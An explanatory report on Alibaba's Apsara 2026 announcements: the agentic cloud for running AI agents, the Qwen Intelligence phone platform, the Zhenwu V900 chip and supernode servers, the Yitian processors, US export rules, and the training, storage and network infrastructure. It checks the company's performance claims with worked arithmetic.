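# Alibaba's agentic cloud and phone agent platform, announced at Apsara 2026

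## What Alibaba announced in September 2026

Alibaba Group, a Chinese internet company best known for its online marketplaces, also rents out computing power through Alibaba Cloud and develops the Qwen family of AI models. On 22 September 2026, at the Apsara Conference in Hangzhou, it presented a roadmap covering its own chips, cloud services, models and AI agents (AI models that pursue a goal over many steps). The new products include the "agentic cloud", a set of services on which companies train models and run agents, and Qwen Intelligence, an agent platform for phone makers. Honor is the first manufacturer to adopt Qwen Intelligence.

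Apsara is Alibaba Cloud's annual technology conference, though the whole Alibaba group uses it to showcase its products. The Beijing business daily 北京商报 reported in *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026) that the main forum moved to a bigger hall that year, the Hangzhou International Expo Centre. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* and Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) are both dated 22 September. Some reposts give the date as 23 September, when much of the Chinese press ran its stories.

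In his keynote, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set a data-centre target for 2032 and conceded that the groundbreaking products of what he calls the machine-intelligence era "have not yet arrived". This fits what Alibaba announced, which was mostly infrastructure on which other companies are supposed to build those products.

### Who does what

T-Head designs Alibaba's chips. Alibaba Cloud runs the data centres and sells the agentic cloud. The Qwen models come from Token Foundry, a division of a separate business group called Alibaba Token Hub (ATH). Alibaba created Token Foundry, which Wu runs directly, on 8 June 2026 by merging its Tongyi model division with a research group, the Future Life Lab, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (2026).

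Alibaba's model builders are also responsible for the phone platform. *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones* (Zhang, 2026), an article on Alibaba's news site, lists Steven Hoi as head of Qwen mobile AI at Token Foundry and vice-president of ATH.

The products these units sell overlap. Alibaba Cloud sells AgentCore, a platform on which companies build and run agents. ATH's model-service business sells Agent Studio, a managed service for running agents, with memory and connections to outside tools. Alibaba Cloud also has a Context Engine that supplies agents with company data, and Qwen Office, Alibaba's AI office software, has a similar product called Enterprise Context. A company that wants an agent with access to its own files could plausibly start with any of the four.

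### What an agent needs from a cloud

钛媒体's *Agentic Cloud，阿里云如何接住模型之后的生意*, an admiring account of the strategy from October 2026, opens with a tester asking the personal agent Qwen Go!, in one sentence, to help get compensation. The agent looked up the order, checked the flight's status, contacted customer service and turned the voucher on offer into 70 yuan (about US$10) in cash.

Rebooking a cancelled flight is a slightly harder job of the same kind. Suppose a passenger types that her evening flight to Chengdu has been cancelled and that she must be there by noon tomorrow. The model reads her message as **tokens**, the small units of text that models take in and produce, and that providers usually bill by. Running a trained model to get an answer is called **inference**. A chatbot can do this once, write a paragraph of advice about rebooking, and stop.

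A model on its own can only write tokens, so an agent also needs a **harness**, the software around the model that carries out its actions. The harness gives the model a list of tools, such as a booking lookup or a seat search. When the model writes a call to one of them, the harness executes it and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. The harness also tracks the state of the job, recovers from failures and enforces permissions. For example, it may let the agent search freely but require approval before the agent spends money. Many tools run on other companies' servers, and the **Model Context Protocol** (MCP) is a common standard for calling them. A **skill** is a reusable written procedure, often with tools attached, that the agent loads when a task calls for it. For example, a skill could set out the airline's refund rules as steps.

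**Context** is the information the model has when it makes a decision. Here that means the passenger's request, the fare conditions, the live seat list, her employer's spending limit and perhaps a stored note that she avoids early departures. Even the best model can make mistakes if its context is bad. If the seat list is an hour old, for example, it may choose a seat that somebody else has bought.

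If the airline offers no suitable tool, the agent may have to use its website in a browser, or write a short program to compare forty itineraries. It does this in a **sandbox**, an isolated computing environment that prevents a faulty program or hostile web page from affecting other systems.

Agents place a new demand on the cloud, according to 钛媒体, because they wait for outside systems, produce files along the way, change their plans when replies come in, and may still have work to do after the user has gone. For example, an agent changing a passenger's flight might have to wait forty minutes for the airline's service desk after the passenger has closed the app, whereas a chatbot would have finished long before. The system running the agent has to store the half-completed refund form and the list of finished steps, then restore both when the airline answers. If a server fails just after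 the agent has paid for the new ticket and the payment record is lost, the restarted agent may buy a second one. 钛媒体 also reports that Li Yuan, an engineer at the Chinese model company MiniMax, distinguishes agents from chatbots because agents have an execution environment and a state to preserve.

Cloud providers have long sold storage, isolated machines and access controls, but an agent needs all of them to work together for the length of a task, with no person watching.

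### Model, harness and context

Alibaba Cloud groups these needs under three headings: model, harness and context. Its chief technology officer, Feifei Li, a database specialist who shares a name with the Stanford computer scientist, says the model's ability determines the quality of decisions, context provides the basis for them, and the harness ensures that the work gets done and keeps improving.

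Each word has its own layer of cloud services, as set out in Media OutReach Newswire's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), a fuller copy of the company's release:

- **AI Native Cloud** serves the model. It covers large-scale training and inference, with the storage and networking that both require. The passenger never sees it, but it governs how fast each step of the rebooking goes and what it costs.
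- **Agent Native Cloud** serves the harness. Its main product is AgentCore. (Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a different product called Bedrock AgentCore.)
- **Context Engine** supplies real-time data and long-term memory.

*吴泳铭说“代表性产品还没出现”，大厂先打响了智能体上下文争夺战* (吕 and 陈, 2026) describes the last of these as a pipeline that stores and processes a company's data, reconciles its meaning, and assembles the pieces an agent needs at a given moment. Reconciling meaning matters because the same customer or project often has different names in different systems. For example, an agent that rebooks business travel would have to work out that an employee number in the payroll database and a name on a ticket belong to the same person.

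The division is not very firm. *从个人生产力到企业生产力，阿里云发布企业级 Agent 平台 AgentCore*, a post from Alibaba Cloud's cloud-native team (阿里云云原生), uses the shorter equation "Agent = Model + Harness" and treats context management as part of the harness. Whether context gets its own term seems to depend on who is presenting and which products they are presenting. 吕 and 陈 also find that AWS and Google are building much the same layers, so the scheme is hardly unique to Alibaba.

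It is still useful for finding faults. A better model can correct weak reasoning, but it won't fix stale data that leads to a wrong decision, or a broken tool call or sandbox crash that makes a sound plan fail.

### From May to September

The agentic cloud was four months old by the time of Apsara. Alibaba had reorganised its AI work in April, after Qwen's technical lead, Lin Junyang, left in March. The reorganisation put Li in charge of the cloud's technology, according to DoNews' *人事动荡余波未定，阿里云新战略能兑现吗？* (2026), a sceptical commentary on the strategy. On 20 May, at a summit in Hangzhou, the company presented a cloud platform rebuilt for autonomous agents, along with a new chip and the model Qwen3.7-Max, according to Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Unveils New AI Chip, Flagship Model, and Rebuilt Cloud Stack* (2026).

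Qwen Cloud, one of the products from that day, is an example of what "rebuilt for agents" can mean. It gives access to more than 150 models from Alibaba and others. leonliao, who writes a newsletter on China, points out that to use such a service, a developer used to open a web page, compare prices and capabilities, and write code to connect the chosen model. Qwen Cloud packages the same functions as skills and command-line tools so that an agent can use them directly.

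In July, during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Alibaba Cloud held a forum called Agentic Cloud. Its theme was that agents are becoming the cloud's "first user", according to 赵 in *阿里云WAIC论坛*. Yang Xinjun, who runs the company's database business, said that users had created about 40,000 instances of its PostgreSQL database over five years, while agents had created about 120,000 in a few recent months.

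Those are Alibaba's own counts, and they measure activity. An agent can set up a database for a single job and abandon it within the hour, so a tripled count is weak evidence that business has tripled. 赵 noted that the forum included no new figures for revenue growth or orders.

Alibaba had already shown much of September's agentic cloud at the forum. Alibaba Cloud presented its sandboxes and a file system for agents there, and Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud Unveils Agent-Native Innovations at WAIC 2026* (2026) already used the name "Agent-Native Cloud". Alibaba Cloud launched Agent Studio on 14 August, according to Pandaily's *Alibaba Cloud's Ambition Is Not Agent Builder* (2026), although 北京商报 lists it among the news of 22 September. At Apsara, Alibaba combined these pieces into one scheme and added AgentCore.

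### What customers could buy

Customers must wait longer for products lower in the stack. DoNews says that the software is already available, the chips may follow next year, and the next model is still in development. 北京商报 calls the chip and computing announcements "futures". In the table, "launched" means that Alibaba introduced a product without naming a later release date, whether or not it has published prices.

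| Product | Layer | Intended buyer | Status on 22 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu V900 AI chip | Chips | Companies that train or run models | Due in the first quarter of 2027 |
| Supernode server with the V900 | Servers | Operators of large AI clusters | Unveiled; depends on the V900 |
| Yitian 720 and 730 processors | Chips | Data-centre users running agents | Due in 2027 |
| Yitian 750 processor | Chips | Same | Due after the 720 and 730 |
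| Upgraded Platform for AI (PAI) | AI Native Cloud | Companies that train models | In use for training Qwen |
| New CPFS file storage | AI Native Cloud | Same | Launched |
| HPN 8.0 Pro network | AI Native Cloud | Same, through Alibaba's clusters | Launched |
| AgentCore | Agent Native Cloud | Companies' central AI teams | Launched |
| Agent Sandbox | Agent Native Cloud | Companies that run or train agents | Launched; sandboxes on show since July |
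| Context Engine | Context Engine | Companies whose agents need internal data | Launched |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Models | Developers and companies | On sale; Alibaba reported scores for an updated version |
| Qwen 4 | Models | Same | In training |
| Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 | Models | Same | Planned, without a date |
| Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate | Models | Users of live interpretation | Launched |
| Qwen-Audio-3.1 speech models | Models | Developers of voice products | Launched |
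| Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Next | Models | Audiobook, film and game producers | Launched |
| Qwen-Image 3.1 | Models | Designers and online sellers | Due later in 2026 |
| Happyworld Arena | Model testing | Developers of world models | Launched |
| Agent Studio | Model services | Companies that build agents | Available since August |
| Qwen AI cockpit | Model services | Car makers | Launched |
| Enterprise Context | Office software | Companies that use Qwen Office | Launched |
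| QwenNote A2 voice recorder | Devices | Office workers | Launched |
| QwenBook agent computer | Devices | Computer users | First public showing |
| Qwen Intelligence | Phone agents | Phone makers | Launched; first Honor phones due from 28 September |

By late October, Haier's health-care arm was running an office assistant for about 13,000 employees on AgentCore, according to 钛媒体. At an event in Shanghai on 2 December, Alibaba Cloud upgraded AgentCore and launched Context Lake, which turns company records and agents' own feedback into context that several agents can share, according to IT之家's *阿里云升级AgentCore并推出多款新工具，每单交付耗时降低约75%* (2026). It also released AutoWonder, an open-source tool that brings agents into software development, and a commercial counterpart, the Agentic SDLC Platform.

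T-Head may have moved the V900's arrival up by two quarters before September. Blockport's *Alibaba Builds Agent-Focused AI Chip, Outlines Roadmap* reports that the roadmap Alibaba showed in May scheduled the chip for the third quarter of 2027, but Blockport is a minor outlet and may have copied the date incorrectly.

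## The chips and servers

Blockport seems to have copied the date correctly. *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance*, a note on the May roadmap by the market-research firm TrendForce, also puts the Zhenwu V900 in the third quarter of 2027. T-Head now plans to start mass production and sales in the first quarter of that year. Alibaba repeated the first-quarter date with its results on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Plans Zhenwu V900 Chip Mass Production in First Quarter of 2027* (2026).

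The V900 is an accelerator, a chip that does the repetitive arithmetic of AI models much faster than an ordinary processor. Alibaba intends it for training and inference. Its predecessor, the M890, came out in May 2026.

### Four limits on an AI chip

A model consists mostly of learned numbers, called **parameters** or weights. To produce a token, a chip fetches parameters from its memory, multiplies them by numbers that represent the text so far, and adds up the results. Its speed depends on how many of these operations it can do per second and how fast its memory can deliver the parameters (the memory bandwidth). If the model is too big for one chip's memory, several chips share it, and speed also depends on the links between them.

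Depending on the job, a chip's speed is limited mainly by how fast it does arithmetic or how fast it fetches data from memory. In training, or when a model reads a long document, the chip processes many tokens together and uses each parameter many times after fetching it, so arithmetic tends to be the bottleneck. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time. The chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory.

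Alibaba says the V900 has 216 gigabytes (GB) of memory and transfers 1,200 GB per second between chips. Its release doesn't give the memory bandwidth. Downing (2026), in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*, pointed out that Alibaba had not given even a theoretical arithmetic speed.

Memory bandwidth matters to a buyer because it limits how fast a chip can generate text. Google's TPU 8t, which also has 216 GB of memory, can read 6,528 GB per second, according to figures from a 2026 conference posted by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. It therefore takes about 33 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. If parameters filled the memory and every token needed all of them, the chip could make at most 30 passes a second, each of which can add one token to many users' answers. A chip with the same 216 GB and half the bandwidth could make only 15. Google also states that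 the TPU 8t performs 12.6 petaflops (12.6 million billion operations per second) with 4-bit numbers.

The number format affects all four limits. **FP8** stores each value in eight bits and **FP4** in four. Halving the bits halves the memory a model needs and the data the chip has to move, and it typically doubles the arithmetic speed. It also reduces precision, since four bits can represent only sixteen different values. Engineers recover some of the lost precision by giving each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor. The V900 supports more types of scaling factor and more block sizes than before, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026).

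Alibaba advertises "native" support for FP8 and FP4, which means the chip's circuits calculate with these short numbers without first expanding them. The M890 already supported both formats, according to the hardware site Wccftech, so the V900 improves on an existing feature.

### What "three times" could mean

Alibaba says the V900 delivers three times the performance of the M890, but doesn't say at what precision or on what workload. Memory grew by only half, from 144 GB to 216 GB, as did link speed, from 800 GB to 1,200 GB per second, so the tripling must come from something else.

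The threefold gain most likely refers to peak arithmetic speed, since chip makers usually lead with that figure. Digital Citizen's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu M890 AI chip with 144GB HBM3* lists the M890 at 0.6 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, which would put the V900 at 1.8. A company that mainly serves chatbots should then expect a smaller gain, unless memory bandwidth has also tripled. Alibaba may also have compared the V900 at FP4 with the M890 at FP8, in which case the shorter format would account for a factor of two and the like-for-like improvement would be only 1.5 times.

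Alibaba has used the same multiple before. In May it described the M890 as three times as fast as its predecessor, the Zhenwu 810E, and around three times as fast as Nvidia's H20. Multiplying the claims implies that the V900 is about nine times as fast as an H20, but the calculation is valid only if Alibaba ran the same test each time.

The published figures for memory and links allow a rougher comparison. The Nvidia figures come from EEFocus (2025), a Chinese electronics site reporting on a comparison that state television broadcast.

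| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth between chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | 80 GB | 400 GB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB | 900 GB/s |
| Zhenwu 810E | 96 GB | 700 GB/s |
| Zhenwu M890 | 144 GB | 800 GB/s |
| Zhenwu V900 | 216 GB | 1,200 GB/s |

Nvidia designed the A800 and H20 for the Chinese market under earlier American export limits, so they are easier to outperform than the chips Nvidia sells elsewhere in 2026. Outperforming them gives little indication of how the V900 compares with those other chips.

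Huawei is the more relevant rival, because Chinese companies can buy its newest chips. Huawei lists a whole machine, a "SuperPoD" of up to 1,024 chips, at up to 1 exaflop (1,000 petaflops) at FP8 and 1.72 petabytes per second of link bandwidth. That is about 1 petaflop and 1,700 GB per second for each chip. Huawei's links are about 40% faster than the V900's if both companies count bandwidth the same way (some makers add the two directions together).

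In his keynote, Wu called the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China today. T-Head makes a narrower claim, according to Zhang Weilan (2026) in *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip*, that the V900 leads Chinese chips in computing performance. This may well be true. If the M890's reported speed doubles at FP8 and then triples in the new chip, the V900 reaches 3.6 petaflops, well above Huawei's 1 petaflop. But that estimate relies on two assumptions and a second-hand number. The V900 also won't be available to buy until 2027, so "today" is a stretch, and Huawei presented newer chip technology of its own a week before Apsara.

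### How many chips a model fills

The memory figure is reliable enough to estimate how many chips a model needs. At FP8 each parameter takes one byte, so a model with 10 trillion parameters, the top of the range Alibaba plans for future Qwen models, needs 10 terabytes (10,000 GB) to store them. At 216 GB per chip, that takes 47 chips. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters. So does the newer Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba had released by the time of its November results, according to 程 (2026), in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*.

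| Model size | Format | Weights alone | V900 chips | M890 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion parameters | FP8 | 10 TB | 47 | 70 |
| 10 trillion parameters | FP4 | 5 TB | 24 | 35 |
| 2.4 trillion parameters | FP8 | 2.4 TB | 12 | 17 |
| 2.4 trillion parameters | FP4 | 1.2 TB | 6 | 9 |

These counts are minimums, and they leave out the scaling factors. In the standard MX formats, 32 values share one 8-bit factor, which adds a quarter of a bit to each value and raises the counts for the larger model on the V900 to 48 and 25. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves arithmetic and memory traffic but doesn't lower these counts, because the next token may need different parameters and so all of them have to be in memory.

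A running model also needs working memory. As it reads, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again each time it adds a word. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text and the number of users. If it takes 100 kilobytes per token (the real figure varies a lot with a model's design), an agent whose instructions, documents and tool results total 200,000 tokens needs 20 GB. A hundred of these agents running at once need 2 terabytes, which would take ten more V900s.

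Agents make this worse because they spend time waiting. While the airline's service desk takes forty minutes to reply, the operator can keep the passenger's cache in expensive accelerator memory, move it to slower storage, or delete it and have the model process everything again later.

Training takes far more memory than inference. One common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, the gradients used to update them, a more precise copy of the weights, and two running averages. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters would therefore need 38.4 terabytes, the memory of 178 V900s, not counting the training text being processed.

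### The supernode and the cluster

Since no single V900 can hold these models, Alibaba sells the chips in groups. A **supernode** is a set of accelerators with links so fast that software can treat them as one large machine. Alibaba's new supernode server, also due in the first quarter of 2027, combines the V900 with three other T-Head parts:

- **ICN Switch** passes data between the accelerators inside the supernode.
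- **Panmai**, a "smart" network card, connects the server to the rest of the data centre and takes over network chores that would otherwise occupy the main processor.
- **Zhenyue** controls the solid-state drives, which can hold training data, saved copies of a half-trained model, and caches that don't fit in accelerator memory.

Alibaba's release doesn't give the number of V900s in one supernode, but the M890 version offers some guidance. That server contains 128 chips, and its ICN Switch 1.0 lets 64 chips communicate at full bandwidth, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*. The switch carries 25.6 terabits per second with a delay of under 150 nanoseconds, according to Wccftech. Wccftech also puts the server's bandwidth on the scale of petabytes per second. But 128 chips at 800 GB per second total about 0.1 petabytes per second,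 so that description is either overstated or includes other traffic.

A group of 64 M890s has 9.2 terabytes of memory, slightly too little for a 10-trillion-parameter model at FP8. If T-Head keeps the group of 64 for the V900, the group will have 13.8 terabytes, enough to hold the model and leave almost 4 terabytes for working memory.

Alibaba also says that the new server can support a "supernode cluster" of up to 500,000 cards, each carrying one accelerator. The cluster joins many supernodes through the ordinary data-centre network, and only chips in the same supernode share its fast links. A port on Alibaba's latest data-centre network, HPN 8.0 Pro, carries 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, a twelfth of the V900's link bandwidth. Engineers therefore try to keep the chips that exchange the most data inside one supernode and use the wider network for less urgent traffic.

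The figure of 500,000 V900s per cluster is a design limit, and the Zhenwu clusters that Alibaba has described are far smaller. China Telecom owns and operates one in southern China with 10,000 cards, which Alibaba plans to expand to 100,000, McNamee reports in the Australian business newsletter Capital Brief. T-Head had shipped about 560,000 Zhenwu chips of all generations by May 2026, so a single full-size cluster would need almost as many chips as T-Head had shipped by then.

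Customers who don't want to wait can rent the current hardware. Wang (2026), in *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service*, reported in July that T-Head was extending its chips into public-cloud services, and EconoTimes reports that the M890 supernode launched on the cloud in August. T-Head also published the source code of its chip software. Developers have written a lot of AI code for Nvidia's chips, and a company will hesitate to switch if it has to rewrite that code. Access to T-Head's source code lets outside engineers find and fix the parts that don't work on its chips.

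### Why agents need ordinary processors

An accelerator runs the model well but is poorly suited to almost everything else an agent does. When the rebooking agent writes a program to compare forty itineraries, that program runs on a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor found in any computer. The browser in the agent's sandbox, the database it searches and the harness that checks its permissions also run on CPUs. Thousands of agents working at once need a lot of CPUs, and if there are too few, costly accelerators sit idle until the tools return results.

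T-Head's current server CPU, the Yitian 710, dates from 2021. It has 128 cores (units that can each run a separate program) and a top clock speed of 3.2 gigahertz (GHz), according to ITPro's *Alibaba unveils custom Arm-based server chip*. Alibaba plans two successors for 2027. It says the Yitian 720 will have faster, more densely packed cores and use energy more efficiently than the 710, but gives no figures. The Yitian 730 will be the first with cores designed by T-Head itself, and Alibaba says it will achieve up to 40% more "SPECint2017/GHz" (a benchmark score divided by clock speed) than the 710.

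SPECint2017 is a standard set of test programs that do everyday computing work, such as compiling code and compressing files. Dividing the score by the clock speed shows how much work a processor does per clock tick. Its overall speed also depends on the number of ticks per second, and Alibaba hasn't announced the 730's clock speed. The new chip would be 40% faster than the old one at 3.2 GHz, about 22% faster at 2.8 GHz, and barely faster at 2.3 GHz.

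The figure also doesn't account for the number of cores, their power draw or their price, which determine how many sandboxes a data centre can run on a given budget. "Up to" suggests that 40% is a best case. The baseline will be six years old when the 730 arrives, so the gain amounts to roughly 6% a year, which is respectable for a first in-house design but modest.

### Who can make the V900, and how many

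T-Head designs chips but has no factory. When Alibaba announced the Yitian 710, it didn't name the manufacturer. Fortune (2021) pointed out that only Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung could then mass-produce chips with transistors as small as the Yitian 710's. American export controls have since largely prevented Chinese companies from using TSMC to make advanced AI chips. The obvious alternative is SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, but it is short of capacity. According to a Bloomberg report cited by ChinaTechNews.com, it is unclear whether Alibaba works with SMIC.

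The manufacturer of the V900 is unknown, and Alibaba has given no production figure, though Wu expects annual shipments of its AI chips to grow significantly. Past volumes are a weak guide to V900 production. *Alibaba unveils new AI chip* (Cheng, 2026) gives a total of more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips by May, but most of these must have been older models, as the M890 had only just come out. Caixin Global (2026) reported in February that demand for the 810E had exceeded supply over the previous year.

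Alibaba counted more than 400 Zhenwu customers in May and more than 650 in September. It doesn't say how it defines a customer, and a start-up that rents a few chips through the cloud may count the same as China Telecom. The growth is probably real, but the customer counts can't be used to work out the number of chips.

Reports differ on the timing of the next generation. TrendForce's note says the J900, the V900's successor, will arrive in the third quarter of 2028. According to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), Wu told investors in November that both chips would enter mass production in 2027. Either T-Head has moved the J900 up as well, or the state-run paper conflated two dates.

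### Export rules and who gets the chips first

The United States already kept Nvidia's most advanced accelerators out of China, but Chinese companies could still use such chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to restrict that too. Under its interim rule, sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Large data centres also need a licence before they can offer substantial computing power to Chinese customers.

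The effect should fall mainly on training. Alibaba's rival Tencent told investors that it could run its existing models on a fairly small number of Chinese chips, but that training its next one would now take longer. Wu was more upbeat about training, though reports of what he said differ. Ganglani quotes him as saying that T-Head's current chips "are already capable of fully supporting" the training of even ultra-large models. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that he expects this by the first quarter of 2027, when the V900 is due. The later date is safer to plan around. Alibaba also intends to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which gives it a reason to present the chips favorably.

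Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, according to Yicai Global and Global Times. Neither outlet reports what share of the training runs on those chips.

Chinese policy, like the American rules, encourages the use of Chinese chips. Beijing wants the country to become self-sufficient in chips, and T-Head's named customers include the state-owned State Grid, China Telecom and carmaker FAW. This policy guarantees T-Head a market but does less for supply, which depends on how quickly Chinese factories can improve, as the Counterpoint Research analyst Parv Sharma noted after the V900's launch. 顾 (2026) reports in *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期* that Alibaba will spend heavily to expand chip production and may still have to lower its data-centre target for 2032.

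Wu expects T-Head to provide the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027. The company will also buy chips from other Chinese makers for inference. T-Head's best chips will go first to Alibaba's own model development and to a few close partners, according to Yicai Global. Ordinary cloud customers who want V900s in early 2027 may therefore have to wait until well after the official release.

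## Training models and serving them in the cloud

A company that trains its own model can rent Zhenwu chips, storage and networking together through AI Native Cloud. One that only needs a model's output can buy tokens from the Qwen AI platform, the model service that Alibaba Token Hub sells on top of that cloud. Part of that service already runs on the current Zhenwu chips. *阿里云灵骏真武 M890 超节点实例正式上线，64 卡可承载十万亿参数大模型* (钟, 2026) reported in August that Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were serving outside users from M890 supernodes.

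### A round of reinforcement learning

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text (pre-training), then teach it to do useful work (post-training). For agents, post-training relies heavily on **reinforcement learning**. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the choices that led to high scores more likely.

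Programming suits this method because automatic tests can score the results. According to 钛媒体, MiniMax's model changes code inside a sandbox, compiles it and runs the tests. If they fail, the model uses the error messages to revise the code. If they pass, the system saves the whole sequence of steps for the next round of training.

Suppose the model tries to fix one bug eight times, in eight separate sandboxes, and succeeds twice. Each success scores 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each score, leaving +0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. The training software then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers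 therefore need many tasks and several sandboxes for each.

MiniMax wants to load tens of millions of sandboxes quickly, start and destroy them within seconds, and scale from hundreds of thousands to millions within a minute. 钛媒体 reports that Alibaba's Agent Sandbox starts about 100,000 a minute. At that rate, going from 100,000 to a million would take about nine minutes, though both companies give only orders of magnitude.

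Producing attempts takes a lot of computation, so the system stores them and may use them more than once, which engineers call sample replay. The software has to correct for the fact that a stored attempt comes from slightly older weights. If the old model chose a token with a probability of 0.2 and the updated one would choose it with a probability of 0.3, the software multiplies that token's influence by 1.5. It usually caps the multiplier so that a few old samples can't change the weights too much.

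Replay also helps reduce the time training chips spend waiting. One attempt may take four minutes and another forty, so chips that wait for the slowest attempt sit idle for most of the round. Starting with whatever has arrived keeps them busy, but the model is then trained on older samples.

Alibaba's Platform for AI (PAI) coordinates this work. According to Alibaba Cloud, PAI-Lingjun, the version for large clusters, uses containers to divide up the machines, tuned software libraries to handle communication between chips, and a separate system to monitor the hardware. The September upgrade optimises inference, caching, sample replay and training together. Speeding up only one of them would leave the others as the bottleneck.

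Alibaba says that PAI completed the post-training of a state-of-the-art Qwen model in five days, according to Media OutReach Newswire. It doesn't say which model it was, how many chips the job used or how long the same job took before the upgrade. Customers can't estimate a bill without the number of chips, because five days on 10,000 chips uses as much computing as fifty days on 1,000. The five days exclude pre-training and are separate from the month-long self-improvement run that Alibaba announced for Qwen3.8-Max.

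Testing the trained model also requires sandboxes. MiniMax samples each saved version repeatedly in real environments, and an unreliable environment can distort the result. If a model would solve 60% of its tasks but 5% of the sandboxes crash at random, its measured score is 57%. Fixing the sandboxes would then look like a three-point improvement in the model.

Huawei Cloud also sells this kind of training. In June it launched a reinforcement-learning service that lets customers set up a task in one minute, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为云发布Agentic AI系列新品 推出200EFLOPS算力集群* (2026).

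### Keeping the chips supplied with data

During training, thousands of accelerators read data at once and periodically save a **checkpoint**, a copy of the partly trained model that the job can restart from after a failure. If storage can't keep up, the accelerators sit idle. Alibaba Cloud's *Highlights from Apsara Conference 2025* calls this one of the most persistent bottlenecks in AI infrastructure. To address it, the company offers Cloud Parallel File Storage (CPFS), which spreads files across many storage machines so that many computers can read and write at the same time.

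Alibaba describes the new CPFS as having "hundred-terabyte-per-second throughput", while IT168's *降低AI存储成本69% ，阿里云发布新一代全栈自研高性能存储CPFS* (2026) has "up to" before the same figure. Neither gives the previous version's speed, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

At its maximum rate, CPFS could write the 38.4 terabytes of training state for a model with 2.4 trillion parameters in about 0.4 seconds, which is faster than a single checkpoint needs to be. The speed matters more when many jobs share the storage, or when jobs read huge numbers of small files.

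Before a computer can read a file, it has to look up the file's location and permissions, and for a small image this can take longer than reading it. The new CPFS handles these lookups on separate machines from the data, so Alibaba can add capacity for either one independently. IT168 reports that lookups are ten times as fast as before and that one file system can hold 100 pebibytes (about 113 petabytes) and a trillion files. At both limits, the average file would be only 113 kilobytes, so Alibaba evidently expects many small files.

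The advertised 69% cut in storage cost is a maximum. According to IT168, it involves automatically moving rarely used ("cold") data to cheaper storage. The saving depends on how much of a customer's data is cold and how much cheaper the cold storage is. If cold storage costs a tenth as much, the customer has to move 77% of its data there to save 69%. If it costs a fifth as much, the customer has to move 86%. A laboratory with years of old checkpoints might save that much, but a start-up that reads its whole dataset every day would save very little.

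DoNews reported that Alibaba Cloud raised its prices for AI computing and storage by up to 34% from 18 March 2026. If the full increase applied to CPFS and Alibaba measured the saving against the new price, a customer who saves 69% pays 58% less than before the increase.

IT168 also reports that the new CPFS halved the average time to start a model in Qwen training and raised peak use of the chips' computing power by 30%. Neither figure has a stated starting point. If utilisation started at 40%, for example, a 30% increase would take it to 52%, or to 70% if Alibaba means percentage points.

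### The network between the machines

In large training jobs, each accelerator usually works on its own share of the data or the model, then exchanges results with the others over the network before the next step. The network also carries each new set of weights to the machines that make the next attempts. Qwen3.8-Max's weights take up 2.4 terabytes at FP8, and sending them takes 24 seconds through one 800-gigabit port or less than half a second through 64 ports in parallel.

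Alibaba says that HPN 8.0 Pro supports more than 130,000 such ports in a cluster and has a bandwidth of 100 petabits per second. The bandwidth figure follows from the port count, since 130,000 ports at 800 gigabits per second each total 104 petabits per second. That total is an upper limit because it assumes that every port sends at full speed. Jobs will get less when several streams of traffic compete for the same link.

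The number of connections doesn't seem to have grown. 钟 says the previous network, HPN 8.0, connected 130,000 accelerators per cluster and could be expanded to a million. Forrester, a research firm, lists HPN 8.0 among the announcements of Apsara 2025. The size of the new cluster is also hard to reconcile with the plan to put 500,000 V900s in one supernode cluster. Either nearly four cards would share each port, with about 26 gigabytes per second per card, or Alibaba would have to join several networks.

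Alibaba says the new design cuts the impact of network faults and upgrades from 50% to 25%, but doesn't say what the percentages measure. They probably refer to the share of bandwidth a machine loses. Alibaba's earlier HPN design connected each machine through two independent networks, called planes, so if one failed, the machine kept working but lost half its bandwidth. With four planes it would lose a quarter, which matches the new figure.

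This matters because one slow machine can delay thousands of others. Suppose a training step takes ten seconds, including two seconds of communication. If one machine loses half its bandwidth, its communication takes four seconds and the other machines have to wait, which makes the step 20% longer. If it loses a quarter, communication takes about 2.7 seconds and the step is only 7% longer. Alibaba does name the baseline for this claim, the previous generation, but it doesn't say how often such faults happen.

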